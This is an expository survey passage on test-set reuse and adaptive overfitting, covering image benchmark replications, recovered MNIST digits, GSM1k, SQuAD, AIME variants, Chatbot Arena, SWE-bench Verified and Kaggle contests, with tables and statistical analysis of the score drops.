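If the new images are harder on average but their difficulty is equally spread out, then *u* is 1 and every model moves down by the same amount on the probit scale. On CIFAR-10 a single shift of 0.47 comes close to all the new scores:

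| CIFAR-10 model | Old score | New score, measured | New score from the fitted line | New score from a shift of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, small version | 83.3 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 69.0 |
| Early convolutional network | 88.5 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 84.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 95.3 |

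The same added difficulty lowers the weakest model's accuracy by about 15 points and the best model's by about 3, because there are few images that the best model only barely gets right. The slope of 1.69 therefore doesn't show that newer models handle harder images better. In the 2018 version of the study, Recht and colleagues already noted that some of the stronger models made three times as many errors on the new set as on the old one, while simpler models such as VGG made about twice as many.

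If adaptive overfitting were growing, the shift would be larger for later models. On CIFAR-10 the shift is slightly smaller for the best model (0.45) than for the weakest (0.50). On ImageNet it is 0.32 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet, a difference not much larger than sampling error. Even if test-set reuse had caused all of that increase, PNASNet's adaptivity gap would be only about one percentage point larger than AlexNet's. These figures depend on the difficulty model, which Recht and colleagues present as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

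### How noisy votes made ImageNetV2 harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained the puzzle about selection frequency in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. About ten workers rated each image, so its measured selection frequency is a noisy estimate of the share of all workers who would select it. An image that 70% of workers would select can easily get five or nine votes out of ten.

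The noise in the vote counts doesn't cancel out, because the old and new images came from different pools. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images for quality, while the new Flickr candidates included many poor ones. A Flickr image with eight votes out of ten is fairly likely to be a mediocre image that scored high by chance. An old ImageNet image with eight votes is more likely to be as good as its score suggests. By matching images on vote count, Recht and colleagues therefore let in new images that were worse than the old ones.

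Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting coins. Suppose one pile holds coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins, and someone flips every coin ten times. A few of the fair coins land heads all ten times, and only more flips would distinguish them from the trick coins. Similarly, the 0.73 for ImageNetV2 came from the same votes that the researchers had used to choose the images, so it could not show that the matching had gone wrong.

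To illustrate the size of the effect, Engstrom and colleagues worked out a simplified case with convenient formulas for the two pools. In this case, the matched set is a blend of images like the old ones and images like the unfiltered pool. With *n* workers per image, the formulas they chose give an unfiltered share of 4/(*n* + 4), or 29% with ten workers. The share shrinks as more workers vote but never reaches zero.

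Engstrom and colleagues then collected new votes from 40 workers per image on all of ImageNetV2 and some of the old images. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new images were therefore about 4.5 points lower, whereas in the earlier votes they had been 2 points higher. Both averages were higher than in the original study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers for reliability.

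Using different workers might also have affected the comparison, so they checked the original votes. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the average drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is responsible. They also matched images on five of the votes and checked the results against the remaining votes, which showed that the five votes had overstated the selection frequency of the chosen images by two to three points.

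Engstrom and colleagues next estimated how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. They did this by giving more weight to the easier new images, using three methods:

| Method | Average drop from the old set, in points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting by the 40 measured votes | 5.7 |
| The same, with a standard correction for bias in small samples (the jackknife) | 4.6 |
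| Fitting a statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The first method again uses noisy votes, so it corrects too little, and the researchers think the jackknife does too. They prefer an estimate of 3.6 points for the remaining drop, so the matching procedure caused about 70% of the original drop. This estimate depends on the statistical model they fitted, though it changed little when they varied the model's details.

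The remaining 3.6 points may come from adaptive overfitting, other differences between the old and new images, or both. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two causes because nobody knows the models' population accuracy on the original source. The average adaptivity gap is at most 3.6 points, or about 5 at the upper end of the margin of error, unless the new images were easier in some way that selection frequency doesn't capture.

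The correction also lowered the slope, from 1.13 ± 0.05 in their own calculation to 1.01 ± 0.09. A slope of 1 means that progress on the old test set carries over fully to the new one, so the main finding still holds. But within the margin of error, the slope could be as low as 0.92. In that case, the 26-point gap between AlexNet and PNASNet on the old set would shrink by about two points on the new one.

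### Overfitting that costs every model the same

Recht and colleagues concede that reuse may have inflated every model's score about equally, and the slope can't rule this out. Such overfitting would produce a slope near 1 with a small constant drop, which is what remains after the correction by Engstrom and colleagues.

Tuning from later years might explain why early models are as overfitted as late ones. The researchers ran code that others had published online, and some implementations of older designs may include such tuning.

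Another experiment by Recht and colleagues, designed to check something else, gives some evidence on this point. They split the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts, held out one part for testing, and trained on the other four plus the old test images. They did this five times for each of three model designs. If developers had fitted a design to the 10,000 old test images, it should do worse on the held-out training images, which had not served as a test set.

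| Model | Old test set | Five held-out parts of the training data | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.6 | 93.5 to 94.0 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7 | 96.0 to 96.5 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 97.2 to 97.4 | 93.0 |

The designs did as well on the held-out images as on the old test set, or slightly better. The result was the same for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where its top-5 accuracy was 92.5% on the old validation set, about 92.6% on each of five held-out parts and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. A constant adaptivity gap of several points should have shown up here. The comparison isn't perfect, because developers chose designs partly for how well they train on the training images. ImageNet's training images also came from more search engines than its validation images did.

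Unlike Recht and colleagues, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the drops as evidence that all the models are overfitted to both benchmarks. This assumes that the new images come from the same distribution as the old ones. The three ImageNet samplings make that assumption hard to defend, since changing the selection rule was enough to remove the drop. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* attributes the drops largely to a change in the data.

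### The lost MNIST digits

Unused test data from the original source could reveal a constant adaptivity gap. Something close to this existed for MNIST, the handwritten-digit benchmark from 1994. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but published only 10,000, possibly because computers were slow then. The other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered them by working out how the creators had processed the original scans, which came from a larger public collection.

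The published description of the processing left out many details, such as how the creators had cropped and centered each digit. Yadav and Bottou wrote a version of the procedure, then repeatedly matched its output to the known MNIST training images, studied the worst matches and revised the procedure. The final version reproduced the known images almost exactly, though about 0.25% of them were shifted by one pixel. To check that the reconstruction did not change model performance, they trained a small neural network, LeNet-5, and tested it on the official 10,000 test digits and on their reconstruction of the same digits. The error rates were 0.82% and 0.81%.

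They then tested a range of models on the 50,000 recovered digits. The table gives error rates in percent for models trained on the original MNIST training set.

| Model | Official 10,000 test digits | 50,000 recovered digits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 2.95 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| Simple neural network | 1.61 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
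| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Best combined model | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Every model did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but the order of the models was almost unchanged, and the best model on the official test set was also best on the recovered digits. Yadav and Bottou credit this to comparing models on the same examples. For nearest neighbors and support vector machines, the settings that worked best on the official digits also worked best on the recovered ones. For the simple neural network, the best size was 700 units on the official digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but sizes in that range performed so similarly that the difference means little.

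Yadav and Bottou conclude that reuse does degrade a test set, but far less than many had feared. Error rises by less than half a percentage point, and the increase does not grow with newer and better models. The relative increase is larger, with VGG-11 making 43% more errors on the recovered digits. This matters because the best models on the benchmark differ by only a tenth of a point.

Reuse may not have caused the whole increase. All the models were tested on the same 10,000 official digits, so if those happened to be slightly easy, every model would look slightly too good. Increases in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The official digits are also not a random sample of the 60,000. Half were written by high school students and appear to be randomly selected, but the other half are consecutive images from only 48 census workers. The recovered digits come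 from many other writers as well. Yadav and Bottou note that the census workers' digits are very clean and add little to the error, so the non-random selection probably had a small effect.

### A test that needs no new images

In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) looked for overfitting using only the old test images. Their method uses adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a model mislabels them. For each ImageNet test image that a model labels correctly, they look for a shift of up to five pixels that makes the model mislabel it, and replace the image with the shifted copy if they find one. Images that the model already mislabels stay unchanged.

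The altered set contains more errors than the original, so the researchers give an error less weight if several images could have led to it. For example, if three neighboring images would all be changed into the same misclassified image, that image can arise in four ways, including being in the test set from the start, so an error on it counts as a quarter. They show that the weighted and ordinary error rates have the same expected value if the model is independent of the test images. A model that has overfitted to the test images tends to get those exact images right and slightly shifted copies wrong, so its weighted error rate should be higher. A large difference between the two rates is therefore a sign of overfitting.

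The method assumes that an image shifted by a few pixels is as likely to occur as the original. This is reasonable for ImageNet photographs, but not for MNIST or CIFAR-10, where the objects are centered.

The researchers first tried the method on ImageNet's 1.27 million training images, which a trained model certainly depends on, and detected the dependence with 99.9994% confidence. They detected no dependence on the test images. For a VGG model, the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no overfitting, was at most 0.96. For ResNet-50, they combined the results of 120 training runs and got a p-value of 1.

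These results are weak evidence against overfitting. Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not be sensitive enough. When they used only about as many training images as there are test images, the test failed to detect even the model's dependence on its own training data.

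## Rebuilt test sets for language models

Image classifiers usually train on a fixed collection of pictures, which researchers can search for copies of test images. Language models train on enormous amounts of web text that developers seldom publish, so contamination is much harder to rule out. When a language model does worse on newly written items, the cause may be contamination as well as adaptive overfitting.

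### Writing a match for GSM8k

GSM8k is a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,300 of them in the test set, that OpenAI published with full solutions in 2021. By June 2024 the best models had reported accuracies above 95%. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checked such scores by testing models on 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k. One is to find how many weeks Marge must work, at $15 an hour and 30 hours a week, to buy a $3,600 car.

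People wrote all the problems, because a language model might have reproduced something from its training data. The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that produces data for AI developers, and paid annotators $20 to $25 an hour. For each task, an annotator read three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Annotators were told not to use chatbots or paraphrase the examples. Wages, including those for the checks, totaled about $180,000.

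To match the difficulty of GSM8k, the researchers estimated how many steps each old problem takes by counting the calculations marked in its solution, then asked for new problems in the same proportions. They call this a rough estimate, since the old solutions are not formatted consistently and a problem with more steps isn't always harder. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems. Other annotators solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped every problem where the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A quality audit reduced the set to 1,375. The new answers were slightly larger than the old ones, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers discarded another 170 problems to make the answer sizes similar.

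They then used people to check how well the new problems matched the old ones. Nineteen annotators looked at groups of four old problems and one new one and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. The new problems may be slightly easier, though this is a small sample. The researchers also scored two older models that had not trained on GSM8k and found little difference between the two sets. But one of these models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its scores could hardly have shown a difference.

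### Drops that depend on the model

Zhang and colleagues report results for 63 models they tested between April and July 2024. Newer systems have since replaced these models, but the scores are still evidence of how benchmarks age. Before each question, a model saw five solved examples from GSM8k's training data. A program graded each response by taking the last number in it as the answer. The paper's figures changed between versions, and those below come from the version in which the largest drop is eight points.

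The easiest way to read the results is to compare models that scored about the same on the old problems. Drops are in percentage points, and a negative drop means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 | 0.9 |
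| Phi-3-medium (128k version) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |

In each pair of models with the same score on the old test, one loses four to six points on the new problems and the other loses almost nothing. If the new problems were simply harder, both should lose about the same amount. This is better evidence than the checks with people, and the image replicates did not offer it, since every image classifier lost accuracy.

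A single drop is still a noisy measurement. With about 1,300 old and 1,200 new problems, the 95% margin is about four points for a model that solves half of them and about three for one that solves 85%. Zhang and colleagues therefore put more weight on families of related models. Averages over the models they list, by family and in percentage points, look like this:

| Family | Models | Average drop, standard prompt | Average drop, alternative prompt |
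|---|---|---|---|
| Phi (Microsoft) | 6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral | 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 4 | about 0 | −1.2 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The alternative prompt uses solved examples from outside GSM8k and words the answers slightly differently. It reduces the drops of the Phi and Mistral models by about a point and a half, but it changes the drops of the GPT models by nearly as much, so the differences between those families stay about the same. The drops of individual models are less stable. DeepSeekMath, a small model trained for mathematics, solved 19% of the old problems with the standard prompt and 76% with the alternative one. Its score on the new problems was three points higher than on the old ones with the standard prompt, but six points lower with the alternative. Much of this is probably due to formatting, since the grader marks a right answer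 wrong if other numbers follow it. When people graded the answers instead, Claude 3 Opus's score on GSM1k rose from 83% to 95%, but the gap between its scores on old and new problems stayed close to zero.

Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama-2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### How probable the old problems look to a model

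Zhang and colleagues looked for traces of contamination in the models themselves. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text given what came before, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text that it saw in training. For every GSM8k test problem, the researchers added up the logarithms of these probabilities and divided by the number of characters *c*:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

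Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th piece of the text and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Dividing by length makes the values comparable across problems and models. A model that has memorized a problem should give a value closer to zero.

Models that assigned higher probability to the old problems also tended to have larger drops. Each additional point of drop was associated with an increase of about 0.012 in the average log-probability per character, which makes a 250-character problem about 20 times as probable. The rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of models by probability matches their order by drop, was 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6. A correlation of 0.36 fits better with the paper's other statistics, including a p-value of 0.03.

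A correlation of this size suggests that memorization contributed to the drops of some models, but the exceptions are too large for it to show much about any one model. Mixtral-8x22B and its instruction-trained version assigned the lowest and highest probabilities to the old problems, yet their drops were almost the same (2.0 and 2.6 points). Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained further on mathematics, assigned the old problems fairly low probabilities and still lost 7.2 points. The Llemma models assigned them very high probabilities and lost little. Their developers published the training data and found a few GSM8k problems in it, so a small amount of contamination does not necessarily inflate a score.

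The probability a model assigns to a text also depends on how much similar text it was trained on. A model trained on a lot of school mathematics will assign high probability to any word problem. Measuring how much more probable GSM8k is than GSM1k under the same model would remove some of this effect.

### Why GSM1k can't name the cause

Suppose two models would each solve 80% of an unlimited supply of new problems. The first was trained on text that contained GSM8k's test set, and it remembers the answers to some problems it could not otherwise solve, which make up 3% of the test set. The second never saw a test problem, but its developer trained 100 versions and released the one with the highest GSM8k score. Both models score about 83% on GSM8k and 80% on GSM1k. The adaptivity gap includes both effects, so comparing the old and new scores can't distinguish memorization from selection.

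If 100 equally good versions of a model made independent mistakes, the best would score about 2.8 points too high on 1,300 problems by luck alone. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Picking the best version could therefore explain a good part of a typical Mistral drop, but probably not the six to eight points lost by the models with the largest drops, unless their developers tuned on the test set far more aggressively. Zhang and colleagues think that contamination is only part of the explanation and list choosing versions by benchmark score as another possible cause. They also mention that developers may have collected training data similar to GSM8k. Such data would raise scores on both sets, so it would produce a drop only if the new problems differ from the old ones in a way the checks missed.

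The strongest models of 2024 showed almost no drop, and Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations. Developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean toward the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If they are right, a small drop doesn't show that a model is free of contamination, because a model that can solve 93% of school arithmetic problems without having seen them can gain at most seven points from memorization.

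### SQuAD, a benchmark with a hidden test set

An older replication comes closer to isolating adaptive overfitting. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, each question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph, and the answer is a phrase in that paragraph. The organizers never published the test questions. Researchers uploaded their models to a platform that ran them and returned the scores, which prevents contamination but still allows adaptive overfitting. The usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

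Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built a new test set of 7,938 questions. They drew 48 unused articles from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's creators had used, took the text as it stood in mid-2016, and gave workers nearly the same instructions and the same pay, adjusted for inflation. They then scored more than 100 models from the leaderboard, exactly as their developers had submitted them.

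| | Original SQuAD test set | New Wikipedia test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet (best model) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 2.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 1.9 |
| BiDAF, AllenNLP version (older model) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 0.7 |
| Graduate students and postdocs | 95.1 | 92.4 | 2.7 |

The average drop was 1.5 points, and the order of the models barely changed. The slope of new scores against old ones was 0.92, compared with 1 or more on the image benchmarks. The better models lost slightly more, as one would expect if adaptive overfitting were growing. But the people in the last row, whom nobody had selected by their SQuAD scores, lost as much as the best model. Their old score comes from SQuAD's published development set, and they answered only about 1,000 questions per set, so the comparison is approximate. Still, it suggests that the new reference answers are a little less consistent and that this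 lowers the strongest answerers' scores most. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting.

SQuAD also shows that an existing hidden test set can reveal contamination without a new one being built. Developers had the development set with its answers and used it heavily to choose models. Scores on it matched scores on the hidden test set for all but three models, whose developers had trained directly on the development set.

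The same team used the same procedure to write questions about other kinds of text. Models' average scores fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while human scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Changing the source text alone lowered model scores far more than years of reuse had.

### Old competition problems with new numbers

Evidence from 2026 suggests that some newer mathematics scores are inflated much more than the GSM8k scores were. Developers often report their models' scores on past papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students. *VeRA* (2026) describes a way to generate fresh versions of existing problems. The method turns each problem into a specification, checks that it reproduces the original answer, and then uses it to generate the same computation with new inputs.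 Experts audited all the AIME items.

The researchers scored 16 models on the original problems and on the fresh versions. New inputs can make a problem harder, so they put a second set of hard problems, Beyond-AIME, through the same process as a control. Scores fell 13.2 points more on AIME than on the control, with an interval of 9.9 to 16.4, and every model showed this excess drop. Among the sets they tried, scores dropped only on the AIME problems, which are hard and widely circulated.

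This fits the explanation for the small gaps on GSM8k, since memory helps most on problems that a model can't reliably solve by itself. Subtracting the control also makes it unlikely that harder problems caused the drop. The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate, though, because it reflects differences between models but not the choice of problems, which matters when an AIME paper has only 15. With so few problems, choosing models by their AIME scores could also have added a few points. New inputs also check for a narrower kind of memory than newly written problems do, because a model that has memorized a solution method can still apply it to new numbers.

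### Publishing the best of many private variants

Developers can also inflate scores on benchmarks that have no fixed test items to leak. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard that began in 2023, a visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each AI model, similar to a chess rating. Visitors keep asking new questions, so developers cannot train on the answers in advance.

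*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organizers of Chatbot Arena let some companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. It discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

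To measure how much luck contributes, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% margin on each rating was about 20 points, which means a typical error of about 11. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable. A company that submits several identical variants and publishes the best rating can expect to overstate the model by the following amounts:

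| Identical variants tested | Expected overstatement, in rating points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 22 |

This calculation assumes an error of 11 points for every variant. The gain grows slowly because the developer makes all the variants before seeing any rating, which is the mild case in the theory. A lead of 22 points corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against an equally good model, but many models on the leaderboard are less than 22 points apart.

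Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is genuine. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. They simulated the benefit of choosing among such variants, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. If the organizers rated the published variant only on votes cast after the choice, the gain from luck would disappear and the gain from quality would remain.

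New votes would not expose every way of adapting to the leaderboard. Companies whose models appear often also collect many of the visitors' requests. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of such data, and its win rate on a set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This gain would persist with new votes from the same visitors, because the model answers their kind of question better, but the higher rating would not show that it had improved in general. Leaderboards that report many scores may be easier to exploit, but Allouah and Duchi, who deliberately attacked four of them, do not settle how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

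### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. It succeeds only if the changed code passes every test in a set that the model doesn't see. OpenAI published the set of problems in August 2024 after software engineers removed faulty ones from an earlier version.

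OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a repair that uses any other name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the bug report. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

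These percentages apply to problems that were hard for o3, and the rest of the set may be cleaner. The known faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of all 500. If they can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

The projects and their repairs are public, and many model developers train on them, so models could have seen the repairs in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that the software had added this parameter around a certain version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair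 or exact details of the problem statement. GPT-5 had been given the correct repair and might have revealed parts of it, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

This is more direct evidence of contamination than the probabilities in the GSM8k study, because the models wrote out the actual repairs. But it doesn't show how many points contamination added to any score, since OpenAI did not build a matching set of new problems. Such a set might also mislead, because builders who copied the original procedure closely would probably reproduce the overly strict tests. Models without inside knowledge would fail these tests on both sets, so the comparison would not show that the grader was rejecting correct work.

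The two faults also reinforce each other, because an overly strict test lowers the score of a model that works out its own repair, while a model that remembers the original repair knows the details the test expects. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. Epoch AI, a research organization, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, its page tracking models' scores.

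## Kaggle competitions and their hidden test data

A rebuilt test set always leaves some doubt about whether the new examples match the old ones. Kaggle contests avoid most of this doubt because the organizers usually collect all the test data first and then split it at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest, but they see their private scores, which decide the winner, only after the deadline.

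Contestants download all the test examples without labels and in shuffled order, so they can't tell which ones are in the public part. They submit predictions for every example, and Kaggle's server scores both parts but posts only the public score. In the two-year Heritage Health Prize, the public part was 30% of the test data, as Lemus and Marshall (2020) report in *Dynamic Tournament Design*. Near the end of a contest, each team chooses the submissions it wants judged. In the medical contests that *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* describes, each team chose two. A team that trusts its public scores too much may pass over submissions that score better on the hidden part.

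With a random split, both parts come from the same source *D*, so the distribution gap drops out of the decomposition:

$$A_{\text{public}} - A_{\text{private}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{public}} - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{\text{private}})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

Nobody chose a model by its private score, so any gap between that score and the model's true performance is due to chance and tends to average out over many contests. Kaggle's public and private test sets are random parts of the same data, whereas most of the drop on ImageNetV2 came from harder images. A random split also takes almost no work, so researchers can study a hundred contests instead of two benchmarks.

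Contestants could still adapt their models to the private test set, because they have its examples without the labels and some methods can learn from unlabeled data. The researchers who studied these contests assumed that this had little effect.

### The 120 contests

Blum and Hardt mention numerous complaints on Kaggle's forums that public scores were higher than final ones. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) measured how often this happens. Several of them had helped build the image replicates. They used Kaggle's published records and kept classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline. They then kept only the scoring metrics shared by at least ten contests, which left five metrics and 120 contests.

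| Metric | What it rewards | Contests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers | 34 |
| AUC | Ranking positive examples above negative ones | 40 |
| MAP@K | Putting the right items near the top of a list of *K* | 17 |
| Log loss | Giving high probability to the true answer, with two classes | 15 |
| Multiclass log loss | The same, with more classes | 14 |

The competitions scored by accuracy allow the closest analysis, because Kaggle's records contain only total scores. For accuracy, the number of right answers can be calculated from the total, and that is enough to calculate the sampling error. The other metrics would require the score on each example.

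### All submissions, then the top tenth

Roelofs and colleagues first plotted the private accuracy of every submission against its public accuracy. If overfitting were widespread, the public scores would keep rising while the private scores leveled off. In 33 of the 34 accuracy contests, the line fitted to these points lay close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. These 33 included the four contests with the most submissions, one of which received 35,247.

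Overfitting might still affect the best submissions, which are probably the most adapted to the public data. The researchers therefore repeated the plots for the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy. In two of the four largest contests, the line stayed close to the diagonal. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, public scores were about one percentage point higher than private ones. In a speech recognition contest, private scores were higher by about as much, which overfitting can't explain. The public part of that contest's test data had only 3,171 examples, and if these happened to be slightly hard, every good submission would have a slightly lower public score.

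For each contest, Roelofs and colleagues averaged public accuracy minus private accuracy over all submissions. Most averages fell between −2 and +2 points and were spread about evenly around zero, whereas overfitting would have pushed them toward the positive side. Five contests had larger positive averages.

### Small gaps with small p-values

In the third analysis, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large a gap luck alone would produce. They took a submission with a known number of mistakes on the whole test set and imagined splitting that test set at random into parts of the actual sizes. The p-value is the probability that such a split gives a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. If the overall accuracy is *p*, the typical gap is about

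$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{public}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{private}}}\right)}.$$

Without overfitting, 5% of the p-values should be below 0.05, 10% below 0.1 and so on. Most of the largest contests had far more small p-values than this. The top tenth of submissions had the smallest p-values, followed by all submissions, and then by each team's first submission, which teams could not have adapted to earlier scores.

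The Allstate contest shows how a small gap between public and private accuracy can have a tiny p-value. It had 59,657 public and 139,199 private examples, and its top submissions were about 55% accurate. For these values, the formula gives a typical gap of 0.24 points from chance alone. A one-point gap is about four times as large and has a p-value of about 0.00004, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

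The calculation also assumes that each submission has its own random split, but all the submissions in a contest share one. Many contestants train similar models with the same software libraries, so their submissions tend to get the same examples right and wrong. A split that happens to favor one such model also favors hundreds of others, and they all get small p-values together. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that this explains the sudden jumps in their p-value plots. The p-values count gaps in both directions, so some of the small ones come from contests like the speech contest, where private scores were higher than public ones.

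However, similarity between models can't easily explain why the top tenth had smaller p-values than the first submissions. This is partly because picking submissions by their public score favors those that were lucky on the public part. In the Allstate contest, this effect could account for at most about 0.4 points, even if all the submissions were equally good and their errors independent. The rest may be a real adaptivity gap or a small flaw in the split. A reviewer of *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* suggested it would be more precise to conclude that there is strong evidence of mild overfitting than that there is "little evidence" of overfitting.

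Some contests had p-values close to what luck would produce, and Roelofs and colleagues take this as strong evidence that those contests were free from overfitting. How strong the evidence is depends on the size of the test set. One of these contests, in which entrants predicted how people vote, had 35,247 submissions. The paper's main text lists about 249,000 examples in each part of its test set, but the appendix lists 696. If the smaller figure is right, luck alone would typically produce a gap of more than two points between scores on the two parts, and overfitting of one point could easily go unnoticed.

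### The contests with large gaps

The next table lists the five accuracy contests with the largest average gaps. The last column applies the formula above to a submission with 80% accuracy, to show how much luck could matter if the split were random.

| Contest | Public examples | Private examples | Likely cause, according to Roelofs and colleagues | Typical gap from luck, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
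| Robot surface detection | 852 | 853 | Split not truly random | 1.9 |
| Decoding the human brain | 1,745 | 2,313 | Data from seven people, split by person | 1.3 |
| Korean machine-learning contest | 209 | 209 | Small test set | 3.9 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 400 | 100 | Small test set | 4.5 |
| Finding text in images | 90 | 210 | Small test set | 5.0 |

The robot contest had the largest gap. Contestants had to recognize a floor surface from a robot's motion sensors. The floor sloped in some places, so the robot's orientation revealed information that the organizers had meant to exclude. To reduce this effect, they cut the recordings into shorter pieces and put separate pieces in the public and private parts. The differences between the two parts were therefore not due to chance alone.

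The brain contest had about 4,000 examples, but they were recordings from only seven people. Because brain signals differ from person to person, the effective sample size is closer to seven than to 4,000, and a model that happens to suit the people in the public part will look better than it is.

A public part of 90 examples leaves much more room for luck. It also makes overfitting easier, because contestants can more easily work out which examples are public. But a small test set doesn't always lead to a large average gap. Another sentiment contest had only 50 examples in each part and is not among the five.

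Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of the five as examples of adaptive overfitting. They also note that in the two contests with the smallest private test sets, the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where overfitting should be greatest. But they looked for causes only after seeing a large gap, which weakens their explanations. Showing that a split was flawed doesn't rule out overfitting, so these contests are better treated as uninformative than as evidence against it.

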